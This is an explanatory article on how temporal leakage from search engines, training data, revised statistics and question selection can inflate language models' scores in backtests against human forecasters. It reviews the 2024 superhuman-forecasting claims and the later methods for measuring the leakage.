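# Temporal leakage and backtesting pitfalls in comparing AI and human forecasters

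## The forecasting gap and the two ways of testing it

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of future events by weighing evidence and past cases, usually because there is too little data for a statistical model. Governments use it for economic and geopolitical decisions, and companies use it for hiring and investment. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can do this as well as people. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which keeps a public leaderboard of such tests, announced that several models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human scores in that comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. Much of the argument about AI forecasting is similarly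 about how testers obtained the scores, which are public.

### Forecasts, resolutions and scores

A probabilistic forecast is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a question with a definite answer. Platforms such as Metaculus, and prediction markets such as Polymarket, collect these forecasts from large groups of people. Each question has a background text, a rule for deciding the outcome, an opening date and a closing date. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known and the platform records it. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, which asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. The question opened on 17 April and was due to close on 30 April, but it resolved Yes on 20 April.

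Until then, the platform combines the individual forecasts into a crowd forecast. On Metaculus this is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and on a market it is the price. The crowd forecast is hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which everyone's combined forecast was more accurate than that of the best five, ten or thirty people.

The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the same 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Scores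 nearer zero are better. The two measures differ most on confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, having forecast 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log score from −2.3 to −4.6.

Under both scores, forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when f equals p. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can reduce it. It is largest when p is 0.5 and small when p is near 0 or 1, so an average Brier score means little unless it is compared with another on the same questions.

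The forecasting gap is the AI's average error minus the humans' average error on the same questions. A positive gap means the humans were more accurate on average.

### Live evaluations and backtests

A live evaluation collects forecasts before the questions resolve and scores them afterwards. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) say this method is appealing because the right answer cannot be in a model's training data when even the person running the test does not know it yet.

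Live evaluation is slow. Questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset took 42 days on average to resolve, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) puts the length of a live evaluation at months or years. A developer who wants to know within days whether a new prompt helps, or how a new model compares with its predecessor, cannot wait that long.

Most researchers run a backtest. They pick an as-of date in the past, take questions that have resolved since, let the AI use only what was known on that date, and score its forecasts immediately. For this to work, the model's training data must end before the as-of date, and any search tool must return nothing written later. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff" that shows when the training data ends. Question sets also become unusable as new models are trained on later data. Autocast, an early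 collection of forecasting questions, ran to 2022, and by 2024 current models had later cutoffs.

Temporal leakage occurs when these conditions fail and information from after the as-of date reaches the forecaster through the search engine, the model's training, or the wording and selection of the questions. In most machine learning tests, leaked answers inflate the scores of every contestant that has seen them, but here they inflate only the AI's. The humans made their forecasts at the time, and the platform stored them with a date, so later information can't improve them. The AI makes its forecast today and has to act as if it knew nothing from after the as-of date.

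An invented example shows what this does to the gap. Suppose the humans score 0.15 on a set of questions and the AI, forecasting honestly, would score 0.18. The true gap is +0.03. Now suppose leakage makes the AI's error look 0.05 smaller than it should, an amount that can be called the leakage inflation. Then:

measured gap = true gap − leakage inflation = 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02

The AI's measured score is 0.13, so it appears to be ahead when it is actually behind. A tie requires even less leakage. If the AI learns the answers to only one question in six, and those questions are of average difficulty, its score falls from 0.18 to 0.15. Adding more questions of the same kind does not help, because it reduces random error but not the error from leakage.

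Leakage biases results in the AI's favor, so it may explain why an AI matches or beats human forecasters in a backtest. Findings that the AI trails are more reliable in this respect, because without leakage it would trail by more.

### The claims of 2024

Three pieces of work from 2024 did the most to spread the idea that language models forecast about as well as people, and only two of them were backtests.

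Schoenegger and colleagues ran a live evaluation on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 participants, held between October 2023 and January 2024. They asked twelve models for three forecasts each within 48 hours of a question opening, and used the median as the forecast of a "silicon crowd". They compared this with the human median recorded at about the same time. The models scored 0.20 and the humans 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85).

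Sample size largely explains that result, and leakage cannot explain it. The spread of scores reported in the paper gives a 95% interval for the gap that reaches roughly 0.08 either side of the observed difference, wide enough to include a clear lead for either humans or AI. Schoenegger and colleagues then tested for equivalence, treating any difference below 0.081 as negligible, and called these bounds "quite wide". FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), by Nikos Bosse and colleagues, points out that by this margin the human crowd, which scored 0.19, counts as equivalent to somebody who answers 50% to every question. It also points out that nine of the twelve models had no internet access, so the median forecast would usually miss recent news.

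Halawi and colleagues ran a much larger backtest, with 914 test questions from five platforms. All the questions opened after 1 June 2023, later than the stated cutoffs of the models in their system. The system wrote search queries, summarised the most relevant news articles and averaged six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4. It forecast each question from up to five as-of dates, which the team spaced using the scheduled closing date rather than the resolution date. A question of the form "will X happen by June?" resolves early only if X happens, so spacing the dates by resolution would have revealed information about the answers. The team also tested the models on 20 events from the months after the cutoff, and the models' answers showed no knowledge of any of them.

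The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, a gap of 0.03. That put the system about 70% of the way from blind guessing to the crowd. The abstract says that the system "nears" the crowd and surpasses it in some settings. FutureSearch, which considered this by far the best paper it reviewed, objected to that summary because the paper elsewhere treats a difference of more than 0.02 as large.

The system beat the crowd in a narrow setting. It forecast only when the crowd's estimate was between 30% and 70%, only on the first three as-of dates, and only with at least five relevant articles. On the remaining 22% of forecasts, it scored 0.240 against the crowd's 0.247, both barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Halawi and colleagues found the first rule on a separate set of validation questions, where the system scored 0.199 against an unsure crowd's 0.246. On the test questions, the same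 rule yielded 0.238 against 0.240. Some of that shrinkage is expected when a system is tuned on one set and tested on another. But the validation questions had all resolved before June 2023, and the newer of the two GPT-4 models had training data up to April 2023, which may well have included some of the outcomes.

The boldest claim came in September from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a search tool and a carefully written prompt. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot reached 87.7% accuracy and the crowd 87.0%. Phan and colleagues called the bot superhuman because it matched the crowd, and crowds outperform nearly all individuals. Their technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, also gave Brier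 scores, where lower is better. The bot scored 0.0999 and the crowd 0.0952, but recalibrating the bot's probabilities with a formula improved its score to 0.0934. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still win if the human forecasts were recalibrated the same way.

The more damaging objection concerned the cutoff. Phan and colleagues had assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023. Danny Halawi, first author of the February backtest, replied that the model had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened at the end of that month, and that the Metaculus dataset contained a question about it. The online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming* includes his reply and another reader's finding that a date-limited Google search could return an article updated long after its stated date. Halawi then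 ran the bot's published code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, a gap of +0.054 where the original result had been a near-tie.

One participant in the discussion wanted someone else to check the rerun before trusting it, which seems fair for a result posted on social media. The two question sets also differ, so the change in the gap doesn't cleanly measure leakage. But Halawi's test was itself a backtest and used the bot's own search procedure. If that search still let in later information, the true gap was larger than 0.054.

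FutureSearch disclosed that it had an interest in the outcome, because it sells AI forecasting and a simple prompt that beat the crowd would have made much of its work obsolete. Its proposed standard is still sensible. An AI forecaster is superhuman if it consistently beats the crowd forecast on enough randomly selected questions from a good platform. None of the three results met this standard. In September 2024, FutureSearch guessed that the best systems could beat experienced individual forecasters but were very unlikely to be close to the crowd.

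### Two groups of problems

Paleka and colleagues collected these complaints into a systematic account that sorts the problems by the kind of doubt each one raises. They first posted it in May 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

Some pitfalls make a backtest result hard to trust because information about the outcome can leak in through several routes: questions whose answer can be inferred from their having already resolved, search engines that return material from after the forecast date, and models trained on data later than their stated cutoff. Other pitfalls make a result hard to extend to real forecasting, even if nothing leaked. A model may copy human forecasts that it finds online, in which case matching the crowd shows little independent skill. A forecaster may top a leaderboard by betting everything on one big event, such as an election,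 that affects many of the answers. The questions may cover only what hobbyists like to bet on, and the scoring rule may reward the wrong thing.

A live evaluation removes the first group of problems but leaves most of the second. For example, in the silicon crowd study, the crowd forecast was already visible to Metaculus users for about half of the 31 questions when the models answered, and three of the twelve models could search the internet. Nobody has shown that those three models looked up the crowd forecast, but the design did not rule it out.

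Paleka and colleagues say they "do not have proof" that the flaws they found would lower the earlier performance claims. They argue that the systems could have exploited shortcuts, perhaps without anybody intending it, and that this makes the evaluations hard to trust. They concede that some flaws may leave the ranking of AI systems intact, because an easy question is easy for all of them. That is less reassuring for comparisons with people, whose stored forecasts gain nothing from a leak. The researchers mostly count leaky questions and collect examples of leaking searches. They do not estimate how many Brier points the leaks were worth to any of the 2024 systems, so we cannot tell from their paper which of those systems' results would change.

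## How later information reaches the AI in a backtest

### Search engines

A backtest that gives the AI a search tool usually relies on the search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often these filters fail on Google and DuckDuckGo in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each, and set the filter's cutoff to the day the question opened. Google returned 38,879 pages, about 100 per question. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b graded every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (gives the answer).

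A third of the Google pages contained information from after the as-of date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page leaked enough to support a strong inference about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Two people graded 134 pages by hand, and their grades matched the model's on 76% of them, with most disagreements between neighboring grades. These percentages come from a very wide search, where one leaky page in a hundred is enough to count a question as leaky. A system that reads only five articles would come across fewer leaky pages.

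One of the questions, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that was first published in 2017 but that its owners had updated with launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose text contained nothing recent but whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried wrong dates. One gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A program that double-checks the printed date would still have accepted it. Pages can also reveal an answer by leaving something out. For a question about a war between the US and Iran by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the two countries' conflicts that ran to 2025 and listed no war. This resembles logical leakage, where the answer follows from the fact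 that the question has already resolved.

Leakage is more common with older as-of dates because pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the Google pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

To see how this affects a score, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages at all (0.244), and 0.108 with only the strongly leaking pages. The difference of 0.134 probably overstates the average inflation in a backtest, because the team chose questions that each had a page giving the answer, and the model saw the leaking pages without the seventy or so clean ones that would normally surround them. As a rough guide, if 41% of the questions in a backtest leaked this badly and the rest not at all, the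 average inflation would be 0.41 × 0.134, or about 0.055. Even half of that would nearly cancel a gap of 0.03, the size Halawi and colleagues measured in 2024.

Paleka and colleagues point out that reading the pages and removing those with later information, as Phan and colleagues' bot tried to do, misses some leaks and creates a new bias. Suppose an early report pointed to the wrong outcome and the publisher later corrected it. The filter removes the whole page, so the AI never sees the misleading version that a forecaster at the time would have read.

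Stricter checking reduces leakage. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting benchmark from Google, kept a retrieved event only if two AI agents agreed that it was authentic and on when it became public. Human specialists examined 500 events and found later information in 8.6% of them without the agents' check and 1.6% with it. The check also discarded many events, from 24% of those about the weather to 73% of those about commodities. *ForecastGym*, published in November 2026, still reports substantial leakage through the ordinary date filters it tested.

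### Old pages in today's order

Even if a filter removed all text written after the cutoff, the ranking of search results could still leak later information. Google ranks pages from before 2020 with its current algorithm, which reflects what has become important since then. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with that date restriction and found an article on how the Electoral College works near the top. That would be an odd result without knowledge of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19. For comparison, they searched for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, and the results did not mention the battle.

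These examples are suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody can rerun the Google of 2018 to see what it would have shown. If the effect is real, it is hard to remove, because each page is old and only its position in the search results reveals later information. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a simple word-matching search or older ranking models, but acknowledge that either may find much worse material.

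### Figures that change after publication

Later information also leaks into a backtest when it uses statistics that an agency has since revised. Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ERA, a Google system in which language models write forecasting programs, beat the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospitalizations by 11% in a backtest of the 2024–25 season. Bracher and Funk (2026) show in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that ERA used the final figures, while the original forecasters had only the preliminary ones.

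Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure was later revised. The two sides were equally accurate where the revision was 1% or less, but ERA's error was 31% lower where it was more than 25%. Bracher and Funk attribute nearly all of ERA's advantage to the revisions. They add that an updated version of ERA topped the live leaderboards for three diseases the following season, so a leaky backtest can overstate the accuracy even of a system that performs well without the leak.

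### Stated cutoffs

Even without a search tool, an AI can have learned later information in training. Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to promise that the training data contains nothing newer. According to Paleka and colleagues, the cutoff may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which may be collected months later. They can also put recent facts in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In early 2025, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January, though the model's cutoff was November 2024.

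Asking a model about an event does not settle whether it has information from after its stated cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, said it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and place, 15 November in San Francisco. They could not confirm this as leakage, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting and the model may have guessed the day.

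Testers can guard against leakage by leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or by using only questions that resolve after the model's release. The release date is a firm limit as long as the developer changes neither the model nor its system prompt. Both methods exclude some questions, and the period between a model's cutoff and its replacement keeps shrinking because cutoffs have moved closer to release dates and new models arrive faster. The remaining questions are fewer and mostly about the near future. Comparing several models is harder still, because each question has to come after all of their cutoffs.

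### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Using old questions and instructing the model to forget the answers would be much easier, but it only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then compared their errors on 477 Metaculus questions from before and after the models' cutoffs. The instruction closed 48% of the difference. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data covers elections and wars so heavily.

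The 52% figure is valid only if the two sets of questions were equally difficult. Li and colleagues therefore compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but differences in question difficulty cannot explain its result.

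Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining difference than other models (0.097 versus 0.067), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't refer to later events.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured leakage in the model's reasoning. They split each explanation into claims, established when each claim became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. When the only safeguard was an instruction about the date, leaked claims made up 5.2% of the weight for Qwen3.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on questions from before its training cutoff. On questions from after the cutoff, where nothing could leak from training, the figure was 0.6%. The instruction was far less effective on tasks where the answer was hard to work out from information available at the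 time. When Qwen3.5 had to rank stocks for the first half of 2020 as if it were still December 2019, before COVID-19 was widely known, the share was 26%.

Adding date-filtered search raised the share on the old questions to 13.1%. A further step that checked every claim and rebuilt the forecast from the approved ones cut it to 1.8%, while the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. This improves on an instruction alone, but the method can only check claims that the model writes down. Li and colleagues' results suggest that memorized outcomes also affect forecasts whose stated reasons show no sign of later information.

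### Why scores before and after the cutoff mislead

Testers who can't prevent leakage might still measure it and correct the score. They usually compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treat better results on the older questions as a sign of memorization. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on questions where it should find no memorization. They gave five leading models questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that keeps adding new ones, and used only those that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd. The check therefore indicated memorization even though the outcomes were not in the models' training data.

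The explanation is that a model's training data is legitimately more informative about the world just after its cutoff than about the world a year later, when the data is stale. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to the same short period in 2026, the differences nearly disappeared. This interpretation depends on the stated cutoffs being roughly right. A stated cutoff that was a few months too early could produce the same pattern, since the shared period starts long after most of the cutoffs.

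Suppose a model's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on questions from after it. The model might score 0.12 on the older questions even without leakage, because it knows that period well. Or it might score 0.18 without leakage, with memorized outcomes accounting for the other 0.06. The forecasts and outcomes are identical in both cases. More questions would make the 0.12 more precise but wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, the leakage inflation could be anything from zero to the difference between the measured score and 1, the worst possible Brier score. Equal scores before and after the cutoff therefore don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage, because the older questions may have been harder and leakage may be hiding that.

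### How much a partial leak is worth

Leakage need not mean that the model remembers the answer. It may have absorbed a few later articles that make the outcome seem more likely. Zhang and Stadie treat this as a pull on the forecast. Let h be the honest forecast, Y the outcome (1 or 0), and w the fraction of the distance to the outcome that the leak moves the forecast. The forecast becomes

P = (1 − w)h + wY

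and its distance from the outcome shrinks to

P − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y).

Write b0 for the honest Brier score, (h − Y)². The new score is (1 − w)²b0, so the leak saves

b0 − (1 − w)²b0 = b0·w(2 − w).

A leak-free forecast of 0.30 for an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.7² = 0.49. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to 1, it becomes 0.65 and the score falls to 0.35² = 0.1225. That reduction of 0.3675 is 75% of the improvement the model would have gotten from knowing the answer. Because the error is squared, the first steps away from a bad forecast lower the score the most. If the leak-free forecast had been 0.90, moving halfway to 1 would have lowered the score by only 0.0075.

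Leakage therefore matters most on questions where a forecaster without leaked information would have been very surprised by the outcome and later text covered it well. The number of leaked questions is a poor measure of the inflation unless one also knows how hard those questions were. The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast toward the truth, but a false or misread article would not do so.

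### Two ways to measure the leak

To separate leakage from recency, a tester needs information from outside the scores. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

If the model's training cutoff is known, the tester can check whether error rises suddenly for questions that resolve after that date. A sudden rise suggests leakage, because memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The size of the rise measures leakage only for questions that resolve near the cutoff. It can also understate the leakage, because some questions are practically decided before they resolve and because the training data may contain little about the last few weeks before the cutoff.

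The other approach uses a comparison model that cannot have memorized the outcomes but whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way as the tested model's. If the tested model's error rises by 0.06 from the older to the newer questions and the comparison model's rises by 0.04, the remaining 0.02 is the estimated leakage. Adding it to the tested model's error on the older questions gives a corrected error. The estimate depends heavily on how well the two models match. For Qwen3.5, it was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the comparison and 0.055 with the much older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

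Zhang and Stadie tested the methods on leakage they had planted. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of general text, mixed with invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The reports stated the outcomes for one copy of the model and omitted them for the other. Scores were not inflated on questions whose outcomes appeared in no reports. A single report stating the outcome inflated performance by about 0.01 Brier points, and 64 copies of it, the most they tested, inflated performance by 0.063. With 64 copies, the inflation was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula broadly predicted this pattern but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions.

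The jump appeared at the right date in the copy that had seen the outcomes, but at 0.052 it was about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "No", so that copy also became too inclined to predict "No". This raised its error on questions after the cutoff and made the jump larger. So a jump is better evidence that leakage exists than of how much to add to a score to correct for leakage.

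### Results for deployed models

Zhang and Stadie then tested four models for a jump at each model's stated cutoff, relative to two control models, and tested five using a matched comparison model. None of the nine tests found significant inflation. The detection limit in the table is the leak size that a test would detect 80% of the time.

| Model | Method | Estimated leakage (Brier points) | Detection limit |
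|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump at cutoff | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Jump at cutoff | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump at cutoff | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Jump at cutoff | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 | Comparison model | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Comparison model | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Comparison model | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | Comparison model | −0.031 | 0.052 |
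| MiniMax-M3 | Comparison model | 0.000 | 0.046 |

All of these tests could easily miss a leak worth 0.03, which is enough to turn a clear human lead into a tie. Qwen3.5's developer gives only a year for its training cutoff, so the dividing date in that model's test probably fell inside the training period. Leakage of equal size before and after that date would cancel out, and the test would miss it.

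A more sensitive test did find signs of a leak in GPT-5.5. It compared the model with stored ForecastBench forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, which could not contain leaked outcomes because they were made before the questions resolved. Against this baseline, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), compared with only 0.034 in the ordinary jump test. The control models in the ordinary test had January 2026 cutoffs and may have memorized many of the same outcomes, which would hide part of the leak.

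The result is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. The method also produced some jumps at dates where no model had a cutoff. The largest was 0.048, which is still below the lower end of the interval for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie describe the finding as a sign of contamination around the cutoff and do not calculate a corrected score from it. That caution seems right, because the jump in the planted test was twice the true inflation.

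## How the choice of questions and of the score changes the gap

### Questions with only one possible answer

Even an AI with no search tool and no memorized outcomes can benefit from hindsight, because the choice of questions may reveal the answers. This is called logical leakage. Suppose that in 2021 a platform asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester who collects resolved questions in 2025 will find this one, since she died in 2022. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a question resolved by 2025 could only have resolved No. An AI that knows the question has already resolved can deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health. People who forecast in 2021 could not make this deduction, because the question was still open.

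Paleka and colleagues looked for questions like this in existing backtests. Halawi and colleagues used a dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could enter the dataset only by resolving Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in an early version of the benchmark that Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025) present in *PROPHET*.

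Even a small share of questions about events that happened years before their deadlines can affect the gap, because such events are often surprises. If a forecaster who didn't know the answers had given these events a 20% chance, knowing them would lower its Brier score by 0.64 on each question. If 3.8% of the questions in a dataset were like this, the average score would fall by 0.024, which is most of the 0.03 that separated Halawi and colleagues' system from the crowd. Nobody has shown that the system deduced these answers, and to do so it would have needed some reason to think the questions had resolved. But a system tuned on questions selected in the same way could learn the pattern on its own.

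The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. A question about whether something will happen by the end of June can be used only after June is over, even if the event happens in March. One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) that meets this rule is dated 1 July 2026. It is about whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, and an official release on 13 August settles it either way.

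The later version of PROPHET still selects by resolution date, taking Polymarket questions that resolved in January 2025. It also favors questions for which earlier news supports the eventual answer, using a formula that includes that answer. Tao and colleagues want to exclude questions that nobody could have forecast from the available articles. But real forecasters can't skip questions on which the news is misleading, so scores on this set are probably better than they would be in practice.

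### Questions written from the news

Good questions are scarce, so some researchers have language models write them from news articles. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, produced 31,510 questions this way from articles published between 2020 and 2024. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, and the answer was Yes. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero. An AI that knows the questions are written from news articles would do better by answering Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions are too specific in this way, although they call that judgment subjective.

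Questions written from news articles are biased toward events that happened, because news outlets report that schools are closing in Nevada, not that schools are staying open in Washington. Companies that fail also drop out of the news. If a firm shuts down in early 2025, its third-quarter revenue is zero. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked what that revenue would be, but a model writing questions from late-2025 articles is unlikely to. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They told their model to write one question with the answer Yes and one with the answer No for each article, which balances the answers but leaves the selection of questions just as unrepresentative.

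Paleka and colleagues tested how accurately a model could answer from such clues alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones without any news. It reached up to 80% accuracy on the four-choice questions, where guessing yields 25%. The much larger models that Dai and colleagues had tested without news got between 43% and 62% on those from 2024, though the comparison is rough because the large models had not been trained on the dataset. Still, a 2021 model with no news can hardly have predicted the events. It probably learned to tell the true option from the three wrong ones, which a language model had generated.

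Paleka and colleagues then rebuilt the question generator with a newer model and better prompts, and the small classifier still scored 55%. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 55% on those from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold.

Sometimes the question contains the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Over 40% of the questions they initially selected included the exact answer, even though the instructions forbade it. A second model's edits fixed about 90% of these cases, and a text search caught the rest. An answer may also have been public well before the article appeared, so for their test set they had a model search for the earliest date on which each answer was known. After this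 and other checks, 302 of 1,000 questions remained.

Writing the questions before the events avoids most of this. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 about the following months. Only 29% of them resolved Yes, close to the rate of roughly 30% on Metaculus.

### Topics, templates and time horizons

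Questions that people write have biases too. Polymarket has many questions on cryptocurrency prices and sports, Manifold has many personal ones, such as whether a user will go to the gym, and most platforms overrepresent US events. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that GPT-5, without access to news, answered 84% of geopolitics questions correctly but only 52% of sports questions. Its Brier scores were 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

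These figures are based on 25 questions per topic, and some of the study's Brier scores look wrong. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes-or-no answers, its score could not have been worse than 0.34. Karkar and Chopra did not score any human forecasters, so their results cannot show how the gap varies by topic.

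Halawi and colleagues' results show how much the gap depends on the questions. It was 0.024 on the first three as-of dates and 0.033 when the system had found at least five relevant articles. The system nearly tied the crowd on the forecasts where the crowd was unsure, which were about half of the total. Nearly all of the human lead therefore came from the other half, where the crowd was fairly sure and the gap must have been roughly 0.06.

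ForecastBench adds questions that a program generates from databases. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) lists 6,435 questions in the benchmark's initial bank, half of them from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. One of the two ACLED templates is whether a country will have more events of some type, such as protests, in a 30-day period than its recent average. Templates for other databases cover whether a share price will rise or whether a French weather station will record a higher temperature. Paleka and colleagues object that answering such questions is closer to statistical forecasting than to judgment about one-off events.

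Template questions make up a smaller share of the tests than of the question bank because Karger and colleagues sample equally from nine sources, but five of the nine use templates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers now know the templates and data sources, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the point is fair. Learning how often each template resolves Yes is a forecasting skill, but it may not help much in forecasting a coup or a court case.

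Backtest questions also skew toward short time horizons. Backtests of a new model must fit into the short period since its training cutoff, and the remedy for logical leakage excludes every question whose deadline falls after the test. For a model with a cutoff four months ago, that leaves no questions about events a year ahead. Paleka and colleagues warn that success on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones.

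Testers often reduce the number of questions further by dropping those that few people have forecast. This removes personal questions, such as those about going to the gym, but it can also remove useful ones. In every month of the second half of 2024, more than half of the questions that resolved on Manifold had fewer than 12 forecasters, and many of these were reasonable questions that had resolved too quickly to attract attention.

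### What an average Brier score emphasizes

The mix of easy and hard questions matters even when everybody answers the same ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance each. A forecaster who knows only these base rates expects a Brier score of 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on the rare events, or about 0.149 overall. Now compare two better forecasters:

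- One foresees every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips: (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125.
- The other has no skill on rare events but gets the coin flips down to 0.15: (0.15 + 0.0475) / 2 ≈ 0.10.

The second forecaster wins, although foreseeing every rare event would be remarkable and probably more valuable. The Brier score leaves little room for improvement on rare events. For the same reason, adding near-certain questions to a test makes any gap look smaller. A gap of 0.04 becomes 0.02 if questions that everybody gets right are added until they make up half the test.

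To compare forecasters who answered different questions, ForecastBench adopted an adjustment that the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes it as

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

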